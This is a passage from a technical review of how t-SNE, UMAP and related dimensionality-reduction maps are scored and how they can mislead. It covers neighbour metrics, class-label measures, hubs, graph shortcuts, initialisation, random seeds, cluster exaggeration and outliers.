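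The published score is usually an average. *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating users from radio measurements, calculates trustworthiness for each point and then takes the mean. If 950 of 1,000 points score 1 and the other 50 score 0.5, no better than random scatter, the overall score is still 0.975. Those 50 could be the last stretch of a trajectory, which matters most for predicting where it goes. Some methods therefore report a score for each point.

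The score also depends on k. On the second map of the six points, recall is 1.00 for k = 2 but 0.67 for k = 3, because each point's third neighbour lies in the other group. With k = 5, every map has a recall of 1, because each point has only five others. According to *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), small neighbourhoods are the most important to get right, but a small k does not test how whole groups are arranged. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, ask whether the k used for scoring should match the number of neighbours used to make the map. There is no standard answer. They also ask what a stress of 0.2 means.

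Trustworthiness penalises errors especially lightly in large data sets because it scales them against the worst possible errors. Suppose that 5,000 points form 50 well-separated clusters of 100, and a map keeps each cluster together but randomly shuffles the points inside it. With k = 15, recall is about 0.15, the level expected by chance within a cluster. Trustworthiness is about 0.993, because a false neighbour from the right cluster ranks no lower than 99th of the 4,999 other points by distance in the original data.

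Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, tried to make bad maps with good scores. They first trained a neural network to estimate a point's score from its vector and its position on a map. They then trained a second network to place the dots to maximise the estimated scores. This network copied a real map for the first ten rounds of training and could depart from it afterwards. They ran 480 experiments, covering six data sets, four mapping methods, four neighbourhood sizes and five targets (trustworthiness, continuity, two other neighbour measures, and all four together), and calculated 17 metrics for each.

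In one experiment, Machado and colleagues started with a t-SNE map of smartphone recordings of people's movements. The altered maps pushed the dots towards one corner and mixed the classes together, yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 and continuity by 0.01. Some scores rose, such as trustworthiness for a map of handwritten digits, which went from 0.76 to 0.91. That map was made with Isomap, a method that measures distances along the data's curved surface. The researchers then moved the dots a little to make the maps look more natural. This produced a dumbbell and a ring in the maps of the digit data, shapes with no basis in the vectors, but the scores barely changed.

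Stress and the distance correlations usually got worse when the networks aimed at a neighbour score. On the Isomap map, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.59. But in the corresponding t-SNE experiment it rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73, so no single metric detected every bad map. Machado and colleagues recommend using several metrics that tend not to rise and fall together. They conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not enough to accept one. They deliberately searched for failures and think one this bad is unlikely to arise by accident, although t-SNE could start from such a layout and get stuck there.

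*What is a good projection* (Telea, 2025) gives another comparison for the movement data. The real t-SNE map has a trustworthiness of 0.99 and the altered one 0.98, but their Jaccard scores are 0.37 and 0.13. The Jaccard score divides the number of neighbours found in both the original data and the map by the number found in either. If all points had the same overlap, the real map would keep about 54 per cent of each point's neighbours and the altered one about 23 per cent. This stricter measure separates the two maps clearly, but it also shows that a t-SNE map with high trustworthiness can lose nearly half of the exact neighbours.

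### Class labels as a yardstick

Many evaluations use class labels, such as which digit an image shows. Neighbourhood hit is the share of a dot's nearest neighbours that have the same label. The silhouette coefficient compares a dot's distance from its own class with its distance from other classes. Distance consistency is usually the share of dots that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class. All three are high when each class forms a separate cluster on the map.

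Jeon and colleagues object that classes need not be clusters in the original space. One class may consist of several clusters, and two classes may overlap. When they do, a map that wrongly separates them will score better on label-based measures than a faithful map, which mixes their colours. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) adds that when a point's label differs from that of most of its neighbours, the mismatch alone does not show whether the label is a mistake or the item reasonably belongs to both classes.

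Label-based measures are still common. *MAPLE* (2026) uses 17 of them to evaluate a new mapping method, and reports a neighbourhood hit of 0.922 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.911 for UMAP. It responds to the objection to such measures by using data sets with well-defined classes. This is only a partial answer, because the vectors of two classes can overlap even when people agree perfectly on the labels.

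Jeon and colleagues instead measure how well each pair of classes is separated in both spaces. If s is the separation in the original space and s′ the separation on the map, both between 0 and 1, then

Label-Trustworthiness = 1 − average of max(0, s − s′)

Label-Continuity = 1 − average of max(0, s′ − s).

Label-Trustworthiness falls when the map merges classes, and Label-Continuity falls when the map exaggerates the gap between them. With only two classes, s = 0.3 and s′ = 0.9 would give a Label-Trustworthiness of 1 and a Label-Continuity of 0.4. In one test, Jeon and colleagues kept a map of six separate discs fixed while gradually merging the six 100-dimensional balls that the discs represented. Label-Continuity fell as intended, although one of its two versions fell only when the balls almost coincided. The silhouette coefficient and distance consistency did not change, because they are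 calculated from the map alone.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues measure precision and recall on the weighted neighbour graph, before the program draws a map. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall measures how well it is connected to the rest of its class. A setting, α, determines what counts as connected. When α = 1, the point must link directly to every other member of the class, and when α = 0, a chain of links within the class is enough.

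They tested this on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, using t-SNE's graph. At a perplexity of 2, precision was 1.0 but recall was very low, and the map broke each cluster into many pieces. At 68, precision and both versions of recall were 1.0. Precision then fell to 0.92 at 80 and to 0.37 at 149, where most of the link weight joined points from different clusters. On the smartphone data, the UMAP graph linked one of the six activities almost entirely to itself (97 per cent of the weight), while the other five formed a mixed pair and a mixed group of three. The map would therefore probably show three islands instead of six, but the layout would not be the cause, because the activities are already mixed in the graph.

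The reverse also happened in data on nerve fibres in the brain. A UMAP map split one class in two, with another class in between, but the split class's recall showed that the graph had held it together, so the layout had created the division. The two scores help locate such faults, but they depend on the labels and do not measure the distances between groups.

Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, propose a measure that takes account of the shape of each class as well. It uses triples of points, with i in one class and both j and k in another. Let θ be the angle between the lines from i to j and from i to k in the original space, and θ′ the same angle on the map. The index is

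CADI = average of (cos θ − cos θ′)²,

so 0 is best. A right angle that becomes 60 degrees contributes (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The angles record how one class looks from inside another, including whether it is long, curved or wrapped around its neighbour.

One of their 19 data sets consists of five nested hollow spheres. The silhouette coefficient was highest for a UMAP map that turned the spheres into separate blobs. A score combining Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity was best for a map with random positions, because the spheres share a centre and the score is based on the centres of classes. Across all 19 data sets, CADI was the only cluster measure tested that always ranked the random map last.

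This is good evidence that CADI avoids a serious fault in the other measures, but weaker evidence that it identifies the best map. AngleEmbedding, which scored best on CADI for the nested spheres, is a neural network that Gunaratne and colleagues trained to minimise CADI, using the class labels. They also note that CADI does not always capture how separate the classes are, and that it requires class labels.

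### The dispute over neighbour retention

Neighbour recall has featured heavily in a debate among biologists about maps of single cells, where each vector records a cell's gene activity. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, describe a 2023 paper by Chari and Pachter as suggesting that such maps are as arbitrary as layouts forced into any chosen shape. They say this criticism relies mainly on the small share of nearest neighbours that the maps retain, and that nobody has shown this share to be a valid measure of structure.

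Herring and Lister propose a graph-based measure instead. By that measure, UMAP and t-SNE preserve the original structure well, while the arbitrary shapes preserve it poorly. They also report that UMAP and PHATE preserve large-scale trends in time-series data, such as cell development. Their account is a conference abstract without figures. The new measure needs independent testing too, because UMAP works by reproducing a graph and a graph-based score may favour it.

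The example of the 50 shuffled clusters shows how both sides could be partly right. A recall of 0.15 correctly indicates that the map is useless for finding a point's nearest neighbours, but the groups are not arbitrary, since all 50 are intact. The disagreement is about whether the exact order of near neighbours carries information or is mostly noise, and the answer can differ between data sets. One way to find out is to measure the same items twice. If the nearest neighbours in the original space change between the two measurements, a map loses little by failing to reproduce them.

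## How much does a map change with the neighbour graph and the settings?

The same hidden states can produce very different maps. The choice of layers, tokens, scaling, distance measure and number of neighbours changes the nearest-neighbour graph (or, in t-SNE, the probabilities), and therefore what the layout is optimised to preserve. The minimum distance changes the loss. The starting positions and random seed change neither the graph nor the loss, but they affect which of many possible layouts the program reaches. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a cluster splits after a change of setting, the program may have rearranged the same neighbourhoods, or the neighbourhoods themselves may have changed.

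### Layers, tokens and distances

Two texts may be neighbours after one layer of a language model but not after another. If a map pools vectors from all layers, a token's nearest neighbour may be the same token one layer earlier, in which case the graph contains chains that only reflect how the network builds up its vectors.

A map with one dot per text needs one vector per text, commonly either the last token's vector or the average of all the token vectors. Suppose one text has the token vectors (0, 0) and then (4, 0), and another has the same vectors in reverse order. Both averages are (2, 0), but the last vectors are 4 units apart.

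Scaling every vector to length 1 removes differences in length, such as those caused by the very long first-token vectors that Ning and colleagues found in LLaMa. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity then give the same neighbours, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

Scaling vectors to length 1 does not help if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose a hidden state has 768 coordinates that vary independently, three with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. Those three account for 78 per cent of the average squared distance between vectors and over 99.9 per cent of the variation in squared distance from pair to pair. Two vectors that differ substantially in those three coordinates are very unlikely to be neighbours, however similar they are in the other 765.

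A large constant also distorts cosine similarity. If one coordinate is 50 in every vector and the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.77. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops a few from dominating, but it also gives full weight to coordinates that contain only noise.

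The effect of the distance measure can depend on later settings, such as the starting layout. openTSNE's *Preserving global structure*, a guide to a Python version of t-SNE, begins with a map in which points of one colour appear at both the top and the bottom. Switching to cosine distance alone does not bring them together. Starting from a PCA layout helps, and combining the two changes works best.

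### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) notes that every point in UMAP's graph has exactly *k* outgoing links, but the number of incoming links varies.

In a high-dimensional space, a point can be a hub, the nearest neighbour of many more points than is possible on a plane. In 768 dimensions, up to 769 points can all be the same distance from one another, and a point at their centre is the nearest neighbour of every one of them, at about 0.71 of that distance. On a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, so a two-dimensional map must misplace most of this hub's neighbours.

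Hubs also affect the layout. UMAP keeps a one-way link at full weight, so with *k* = 15 a hub may be linked to hundreds of points that pull on its dot from different parts of the map. Hubs also shorten paths through the graph, because any two points that have the same hub as a neighbour are at most two links apart.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research that found hubs in many kinds of data, including text representations similar to those of large language models. Hubs can harm methods that rely on nearest neighbours, but the paper questions whether they are always a nuisance. According to its title, the hubs in a language model's predictions are frequent tokens that depend on the context. A hub in a graph of hidden states might likewise represent something common, or it might be a product of the geometry. Counting each point's incoming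 links will reveal the hubs, but telling these two cases apart requires looking at the inputs behind them.

### The number of neighbours and false shortcuts

One example is a set of 23 points arranged in a U. Each arm is 10 units long and has 11 points spaced one unit apart. The arms are 2.5 units apart, and a single point midway between their lower ends joins them. If the points are successive states of a system, the system moves from one tip down to the bottom and up to the other tip.

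With *k* = 2, each tip links to the two points below it on its own arm, at distances 1 and 2. The shortest path between the tips runs down one arm, across the bottom and up the other, for a length of 10 + 2.5 + 10 = 22.5. With *k* = 3, the tips link directly, because they are 2.5 units apart and the next point down each arm is 3 units away. The shortest path between them is then 2.5. With *k* = 1, no path connects the tips, because the midpoint links to only one arm.

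This change is hardly visible in the neighbourhoods. With *k* = 3 the graph has 69 outgoing links, and only the two between the tips connect one arm to the other, so 97 per cent of the links follow the curve. Yet the path between the tips is 89 per cent shorter than with *k* = 2. Points with no false links are also affected. The two points three steps below the tips are 16.5 units apart along the graph when *k* = 2, but only 8.5 when *k* = 3.

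Paths are more fragile than neighbourhoods because a path can depend on any link in the graph, not just the links of one point. A bad link worsens a neighbourhood score only slightly, since the score is an average, but a shortest-path calculation will use that link wherever it shortens a path. The link between the tips correctly records that they are 2.5 units apart in the original space, but it is false as a route because the system never crossed that gap.

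The effect of a shortcut also depends on the mapping method. Isomap is designed to preserve shortest-path distances, so it would draw the tips close together. UMAP would give the link between the tips a weight of 0.39, compared with 1 for a link between adjacent points on an arm, so it would pull the tips together more weakly. PHATE's random walks reduce the influence of a single shortcut. A shortcut can also distort arrows computed by averaging over graph neighbours.

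The value of *k* at which the shortcut appears depends on the earlier choices and on the sample. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation leaves the arms about 6.7 spacings apart instead of 2.5, and the tips do not link until *k* = 7. If the point two steps below one tip is missing, that tip's second neighbour is the other tip, so the shortcut appears at *k* = 2.

Other features of a graph are less sensitive. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* ranks points by PageRank, which gives a point a high score if many points link to it, especially high-scoring ones. On images of handwritten digits and of clothing, the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.95 across neighbourhood sizes from 5 to 100. This is good evidence that neighbourhood size barely affects which points are central in those data sets. Paths may be less stable, because one shortcut can change many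 of them without much effect on the ranking.

### Perplexity and link weights

Perplexity in t-SNE plays a similar role to *k* in UMAP. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE can capture large-scale structure if the perplexity is high enough. In its example, the complete structure appeared only when the perplexity exceeded 30 per cent of the number of points. For 10,000 points, that would mean a perplexity above 3,000, far above the usual range.

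Wang and colleagues studied a different setting, λ, in a version of t-SNE that takes a weighted graph as its input. The program raises the probabilities of each point's neighbours to a power chosen so that they add up to λ, then divides them by λ so that they add up to 1 again. For a point whose three neighbours have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

| λ | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour |
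|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The probabilities become equal when λ matches the number of neighbours, and above that value their order reverses. The same value of λ can therefore reverse the order for a point with few neighbours but only even out the probabilities for a point with many. If the probabilities start out equal, λ has no effect.

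To isolate the effect of λ, Wang and colleagues varied it across 16 values from 0.1 to 150 while keeping the graph, starting positions, random seed and optimiser settings fixed. They aligned each pair of maps by rotation and reflection, then measured how far the dots had moved relative to the size of the layout. The average movement was 0.854 for Cora and 0.193 for PubMed, both citation networks, and 0.095 for a graph of handwritten digits. PubMed had the most uneven numbers of links per point of the six graphs tested, so uneven link counts alone did not predict how far the dots would move.

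For comparison, runs with different random starting positions differed by roughly 17 to 27 per cent. On the digits, changing λ moved the dots less than changing the random start typically did, but on Cora it moved them much more. Anyone who changed λ and the start together could easily have attributed the digits' movement to the wrong cause.

On Cora, the movement also changed how well the map preserved document classes. A score combining Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity rose from 0.922 at λ = 1 to 0.966 at λ = 20, then fell at higher λ. In a separate test on 10,000 digit images, *k* = 15 and *k* = 30 gave nearly the same score. Both results are based on class labels, so they do not show that distances or paths were preserved equally well.

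*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) found that UMAP is largely insensitive to link weights. Its maps of cells from the worm *C. elegans* kept their main structures after severe changes to the weights of existing links, even when weak links were made strong and strong ones weak. For those data, the presence of a link mattered more than its weight. This differs from the result on Cora, but the two studies used different programs and data, and checking whether the main structures remain is a looser test than measuring how far points move.

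UMAP's minimum distance setting changes the similarity curve on the map but not the links in the neighbour graph or their weights. Dots closer together than the minimum count as almost fully similar, so the algorithm does little to pull them closer. A higher setting therefore spreads out the dots within a cluster. Because how tightly a cluster is packed depends partly on this setting, it is a poor guide to the cluster's density in the original space.

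### Starting positions

Van der Maaten and Hinton started t-SNE from a random cloud, whereas UMAP normally starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, or a spectral embedding. This method gives points linked in the graph similar coordinates by minimising the sum of vᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² over all links while keeping the overall spread of the dots fixed.

A map can depend heavily on where its points start. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) mapped 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle, changing only the starting positions. From random starts, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. With a PCA start for t-SNE and a spectral start for UMAP, both recovered the circle.

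Kobak and Linderman were replying to a 2019 paper by Becht and colleagues, which had argued that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE and is more consistent between runs. That comparison had used a random start for t-SNE and a spectral start for UMAP. Kobak and Linderman repeated it with both kinds of start for each method, using the original three sets of single-cell data, which contained between 320,000 and 820,000 cells:

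| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

Reproducibility here is the correlation between cells' coordinates in a map of a random subsample and the same cells' coordinates in the map of the full data. The table is strong evidence that the starting positions produced most of the advantage that Becht and colleagues attributed to UMAP. But even the informed starts reached distance correlations of only about 0.3 on the third data set, so an informed start does not guarantee a faithful large-scale layout.

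The forces in the two methods help explain the result. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) describes them as near-sighted, because dots attract and repel each other effectively only within a limited range. In the paper's tests, UMAP did substantially worse from random starts, even after the other settings were adjusted. The poor results were also consistent between runs, so rerunning the program would not have exposed the problem. The theoretical explanation in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) is that UMAP's updates refine the spectral layout locally but cannot recover large-scale structure that was absent at the start.

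Studies of curved surfaces support this account. In *ActUp* (2023), neither t-SNE nor UMAP could unroll a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions) without the spectral start. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) applied UMAP to a long flat strip. Random starts broke the strip into pieces. An ordinary spectral start could also produce knots or breaks, though running the program for longer could remove some of these faults. A spectral start with selected coordinates gave a clearer map.

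An informed start must also suit the data. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) found that UMAP preserved the large-scale structure of several nonlinear examples when it started from a spectral layout, but failed to when it started from PCA. However, a spectral layout reproduces errors in the graph. For the 23 points with *k* = 3, the link between the tips would bend the starting layout towards a closed loop. PCA uses the coordinates instead of the graph, so it would start with the correct U.

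The argument that t-SNE can capture large-scale structure at a high perplexity also qualifies Kobak and Linderman's account, because they used typical settings. At those settings, the positions of distant groups depend largely on the starting layout, so it makes sense to examine that layout directly when drawing conclusions from them.

### Random seeds

UMAP can give different results even when the data and settings stay the same. Jung, Fujiwara and Jo (2025), in *GhostUMAP2*, identify three sources of randomness in the software: it adds a little noise to the starting positions, picks random points to repel during negative sampling, and runs parallel calculations whose order can vary. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, point out that the order of the sampling steps affects the repulsion between dots. Their alternative calculates all the forces from the same set of positions, then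 moves all the dots at once. This makes runs more consistent but measurably reduces fidelity.

Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show which features of the map depend on that seed. One way to find out is to run the program many times with different seeds. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) did this with UMAP on 31 data sets. They made 1,000 maps of each data set with under 100,000 points, and fewer maps of the larger ones. The maps varied much more for some data sets than for others. For a data set made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run.

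UMAP produced almost the same map every time from points drawn from a three-dimensional normal distribution, but the map contained dense and sparse areas that reflected only noise in the sample. Every run used the same sample, so comparing the runs could not reveal this. Adding a little random noise to the data before each run and taking the median position of each dot across runs reduced the false structure. Nylund and colleagues found that noise levels of 1 and 5 per cent had little effect on the average quality scores.

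Running UMAP hundreds of times is slow, so *GhostUMAP* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2024) introduced a way to find unstable points in a single run. The program gives each point several "ghosts" that share its original vector, but each ghost receives its own random repulsions. The ordinary points act on the ghosts without being affected by them, so the map stays the same. If a point's ghosts finish far apart, chance largely determined where the point landed.

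GhostUMAP2 also varies the starting positions. It places a point's ghosts at random within a distance *r* of the point's starting position, and calls the point (*r*, *d*)-stable if they all finish within a distance *d* of the point's final position. The map is scaled to a width of 1, so when *r* = *d* = 0.1, both distances are a tenth of the map's width. The program stops tracking some ghosts early, which cuts the running time by up to 60 per cent while still finding about 90 per cent of the unstable points.

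Jung and colleagues give the example of an image that could be a 0 or a 2. Some of its ghosts land near the zeros and others near the twos, so a single map would make its position look more certain than it is. The same test could flag an uncertain checkpoint on a trajectory. But all the ghosts use the same neighbour graph, so a false shortcut in that graph could give them all the same misleading position. Jung and colleagues distinguish the instability that ghosts reveal from distortion.

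### Changes to the data

A different sample of the data might have given a different map. Lambert and colleagues used t-SNE on points from an S-shaped sheet. The sheet tore in different places when they changed the perplexity, and two maps that differed only in the number of points had very little in common. When the bottom half of the S had a tenth as many points as the top half, t-SNE shrank the bottom half and sometimes detached it. A trajectory can also be unevenly sampled, for example if a researcher saves checkpoints often early in training and rarely later.

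McInnes and colleagues reported that UMAP was significantly more stable than t-SNE when they mapped subsamples of a large set of cell measurements. Kobak and Linderman's results suggest that different starting positions could explain at least part of this advantage.

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, tested several methods more broadly. They used five data sets of 1,440 to 6,188 items, including images, newsgroup posts and single cells, and changed each in three ways:

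- They drew new samples from the data with replacement, varying the sample size by up to 10 per cent.
- They duplicated unusual points, adding up to 10 per cent to the data.
- They added random noise to every coordinate, with a strength of up to 0.02 relative to the range of the data.

At each strength, they made ten altered versions of the data and mapped each one with PCA, MDS, t-SNE and UMAP. For t-SNE and UMAP, they used five random seeds per version. They compared each map with the altered data it was made from, using trustworthiness, continuity, scale-normalised stress and two cluster measures. They separately tracked the 10 per cent of points whose scores varied most.

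t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, yet it could still be sensitive to small changes. On a set of 2,700 blood cells, its trustworthiness fell as the researchers duplicated outliers, although it stayed above UMAP's throughout. With only 2 per cent more points, one mixed cluster became more compact, and cells of one type spread out among those of another. On the *C. elegans* cells, which follow branching paths of development, noise of strength 0.02 made the paths less distinct and caused some structures to collapse towards the centre.

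Duplicating 1 per cent of the *C. elegans* cells left only one of several developmental paths clearly visible on the PCA map. Extra copies of distant points can rotate PCA's axes. The MDS map unexpectedly improved, and with 10 per cent more points it showed paths that had been hard to see. A version of PCA designed to resist outliers was more stable than ordinary PCA but had lower trustworthiness and continuity.

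In a further test with repeated resampling, UMAP's distances varied substantially more than t-SNE's, even though the two methods had similar average trustworthiness. McInnes and colleagues reported the opposite ranking, but with different data and measures. Hasan and colleagues do not claim a general ranking, and they set no threshold for acceptable change. Because their scores measure neighbourhoods rather than the shape of a path, they judged the damage to the developmental paths by looking at the maps.

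In *Visualizing stability*, Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026) measure the sensitivity of a t-SNE map by calculating the derivative of each dot's position with respect to each input coordinate. The derivative shows how far and in which direction the dot would move after a very small change in that coordinate. The method can identify the coordinates that influence a dot most without making hundreds of new maps. But derivatives describe only very small changes to the current data, so a small derivative does not rule out a sudden jump between clusters farther along a route, like the one Liu and colleagues observed.

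## Do clusters and gaps on a map exist in the data?

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show groups as separate if they are far enough apart in the original space. But a t-SNE map can also show clear clusters when the data are barely clustered, or show no clusters when the data have them.

### What t-SNE is guaranteed to show

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) reviews the earlier proofs. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019), among others, showed that if the data consist of roughly spherical clusters with enough space between them, t-SNE's usual optimisation produces a map with separate clusters. Another proof covers samples from mixtures of well-separated log-concave distributions, a broad single-peaked family that includes the bell curve. Much of the separation on the map arises in the early steps of the run, when the program multiplies every p.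 Cai and Ma (2022) proved that in the limit this phase is equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in a graph.

These guarantees cover whether clusters in the data will appear on the map, but a reader who has only the map needs to know whether the clusters it shows exist in the data. The guarantees also depend on conditions that real data may not meet. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Yang and colleagues (2021) on real data sets that have clear clusters but don't meet the conditions. t-SNE failed to show those clusters faithfully, even after reasonable tuning.

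### Why weak clusters can look strong

t-SNE's probabilities depend on the differences between squared distances, not on their ratios. Suppose someone adds the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points. Each term in the formula for p(j|i) changes from exp(−d²/2σᵢ²) to

exp(−(d² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−d²/2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same. The same σᵢ therefore still gives the requested perplexity, and each layout has the same loss as before.

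Suppose two large groups are the same size, and the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. The silhouette of a point is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other points in its own group and b is its average distance from the points in the other group.

| Constant added | Squared distances | Ratio of distances | Silhouette |
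|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 9 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11 and 19 | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 101 and 109 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 and 1,009 | 1.004 | 0.004 |

All four data sets produce the same t-SNE map. In the first data set, points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group, while in the last, all points are almost equally far apart.

Vectors with these distances exist. We can add 1,000 to every squared distance by giving each point its own extra coordinate, which is √500 ≈ 22.4 for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ by 22.4 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 500 + 500 to their squared distance.

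t-SNE also ignores the overall scale of the data. By combining shrinking with adding a constant, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set with a well-defined silhouette, and any fraction ε above 0 and up to 1, there is an "impostor" whose average silhouette is ε times the original. The two data sets have the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, where a possible map is any layout at which the gradient is zero. They built such an impostor from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE map was essentially indistinguishable from the real one, although its clusters were much weaker.

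The result shows that a wide gap on the map is not evidence of a wide gap in the data, but it does not show that the groups in an impostor are imaginary. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, and a method that uses only neighbours would still find the groups. Whether such a faint difference counts as a cluster is partly a matter of definition, but a reader who sees two islands will normally assume a stronger separation. The silhouette, calculated from the original vectors, measures how strong the separation is.

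The same property can be useful because independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can partly ignore it. Bergam and colleagues sampled two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became more alike, but the two clusters looked much the same on the map. However, the amount that real noise adds is never exactly constant. If noise in 768 coordinates added an average of 1,000 to the squared distances, the amount would typically vary by about 51 from pair to pair, far more than the difference of 8 between the groups in the table. Noise of this kind is therefore unlikely to produce the faintest impostors, which are mathematical constructions.

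Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which removes the exact invariance because PCA can discard some of the added coordinates. In tests with two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still produced similar maps from data with very different silhouettes. UMAP has a similar invariance. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating a link's weight, so adding a constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance, would leave its graph unchanged. The UMAP map of the impostor cells looked broadly the same, though the clusters changed position.

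A further theorem shows that any map t-SNE produces could have come from data with hardly any structure. For any data set, there is another with the same number of points that can give the same map, even though all its squared distances lie within 1 per cent of the same value. Bergam and colleagues illustrated this with 200 nearly equidistant points, where small changes in the distances produced very different maps. They chose the changes to produce those maps, so the demonstration does not show how often chance would do the same. When the original distances are nearly equal, the map depends on very small differences between them, and a researcher needs independent evidence that those differences are meaningful.

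### How a single point can hide clusters

Clusters in the data can also disappear from a map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the two clusters. When they added a single "poison" point at the average of the others and ran t-SNE again, the clusters disappeared, while PCA's map hardly changed.

The added point is a hub, meaning it is the nearest neighbour of most other points. Much of their probability therefore goes to the hub, which leaves less for their own clusters. The hub's share grows as perplexity decreases.

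With a perplexity of 1, adding a single point to each of two datasets can leave t-SNE unable to distinguish the clustered one from the unclustered one. Take one set of n points in which every squared distance is 1, and another with two equal groups, in which the squared distance is 1 within a group and 3 between groups. The silhouette is 0 for the first set and about 0.42 for the second. Now add to each set the mean of its points. The squared distance from the mean to every other point is 1/2 − 1/(2n) in the first set and 1 − 1/(2n) in the second. Both are less than 1, so the mean is the nearest neighbour of every original point in both sets. At this perplexity t-SNE assigns all of a point's probability to its nearest neighbour, so the two sets have the same probabilities.

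That theorem applies to an extreme setting that few people use, but the experiments suggest that the problem also occurs at ordinary perplexities. Even among 5,000 points, a single one had a large effect. One such point affected UMAP less, although several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

Bergam and colleagues tested text representations using 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each encoded by the language model RoBERTa as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map. Ordinary articles would probably do less harm, because the researchers designed each poison point to connect the topics by combining the centre of a cluster with the average of ten random articles. But someone could create a poison point by accident. Adding the average of all the hidden states to a map as a landmark would place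 a point where it can do the most damage.

### Why distant outliers move closer

t-SNE cannot draw an extreme outlier, whatever the data. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty strip that separates it from the other points, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). For a large number of points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map, even if it is a million in the original space.

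This happens because an outlier's p values have a minimum total, while its q values do not. The outlier's own probabilities add up to 1 however far away it is, so after averaging, its p values add up to at least about 1/(2n). Suppose that n other dots sit at almost the same spot and the outlier's dot is at a distance d from them. Its q values then add up to about 1/(n(1 + d²)). At d = 3 this is 1/(10n), a fifth of the lowest possible p total, so attraction exceeds repulsion and the dot moves inward. If the p total is at its minimum, the two forces balance at d = 1, regardless of the outlier's original distance.

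In practice, the ratio on t-SNE maps seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other dots. One test used 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. UMAP also hid distant outliers and tended to place them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did.

This evidence conflicts with the advice of Jeon and colleagues, who rate t-SNE and UMAP as better than PCA for identifying outliers. They rely mainly on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which people did this best with t-SNE and UMAP. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an outlier. Participants in the user study decided whether a point belonged to a cluster, and a small gap on the map is enough for that. Bergam and colleagues ask whether the map shows how far away a point is, which it cannot do reliably. But the fraud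 example involves membership as well as distance, so the advice is unsafe even for the easier task of judging membership. The distance from a vector to its nearest neighbours in the original space is a better guide to whether it is unusual.

### Where a map tears

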